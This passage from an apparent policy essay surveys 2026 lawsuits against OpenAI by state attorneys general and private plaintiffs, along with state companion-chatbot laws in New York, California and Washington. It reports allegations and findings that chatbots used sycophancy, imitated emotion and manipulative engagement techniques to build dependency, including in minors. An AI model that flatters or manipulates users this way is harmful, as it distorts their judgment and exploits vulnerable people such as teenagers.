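State governments have found a way around part of this problem. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight attorneys general filed on October 14, four months after Florida filed a similar one. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that it tried to increase engagement and build dependency.

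A deception claim concerns what a company told the public, so it depends less on proving why a particular user became ill. Section 230 is also a weak defense, because the company made the statements itself. OpenAI has pledged not to optimize for time spent, and if internal documents showed that it had broken that pledge, a state could argue that it had misled its users. But the state could win such a case without doing anything about the chatbot's flattery.

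On the day the eight states sued, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more private suits in San Francisco. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). The claims in all of these suits are still allegations. Discovery may matter as much as any verdict, because plaintiffs will ask for OpenAI's safety tests and records of how it chose between versions, which outsiders have had no other way to see.

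Legal action over chatbots is coming faster than it did over feeds. Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, and the states filed their main lawsuit against Meta 17 years later. Florida sued OpenAI less than four years after ChatGPT's launch. Jennifer King, who studies privacy at Stanford University, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers will not have "5-7 years to drag out" their plans for children and teenagers.

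### Laws written for chatbots

Laws on addictive feeds mostly do not cover chatbots. California restricts social media platforms' use of algorithms to deliver such feeds to children, and in May 2026 its attorney general asked for comments on rules for checking ages and getting parents' consent (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Kicks Off Rulemaking For Social Media Addiction Law*). But the law defines an addictive feed in terms of media that users create or share. Chatbots write their own replies, which puts them outside this law and also weakens their makers' protection under Section 230.

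Some states have therefore passed separate rules. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires companies to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California requires a similar reminder for minors, with a suggestion to take a break, and lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000.

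An early draft of the California bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed. Washington State went further in 2026 with a law against manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a companion chatbot. The New Mexico judge's August order, a ruling about feeds, also restricts Meta's AI chatbots.

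Rules against particular techniques suit chatbots better than time limits do. OpenAI gains more from frequent visits than from long ones, and a teenager who talks to a companion for 40 minutes four times a day might never see a reminder that appears after three hours. Flattery can also sway people's judgment within one short conversation, as Cheng and colleagues found.
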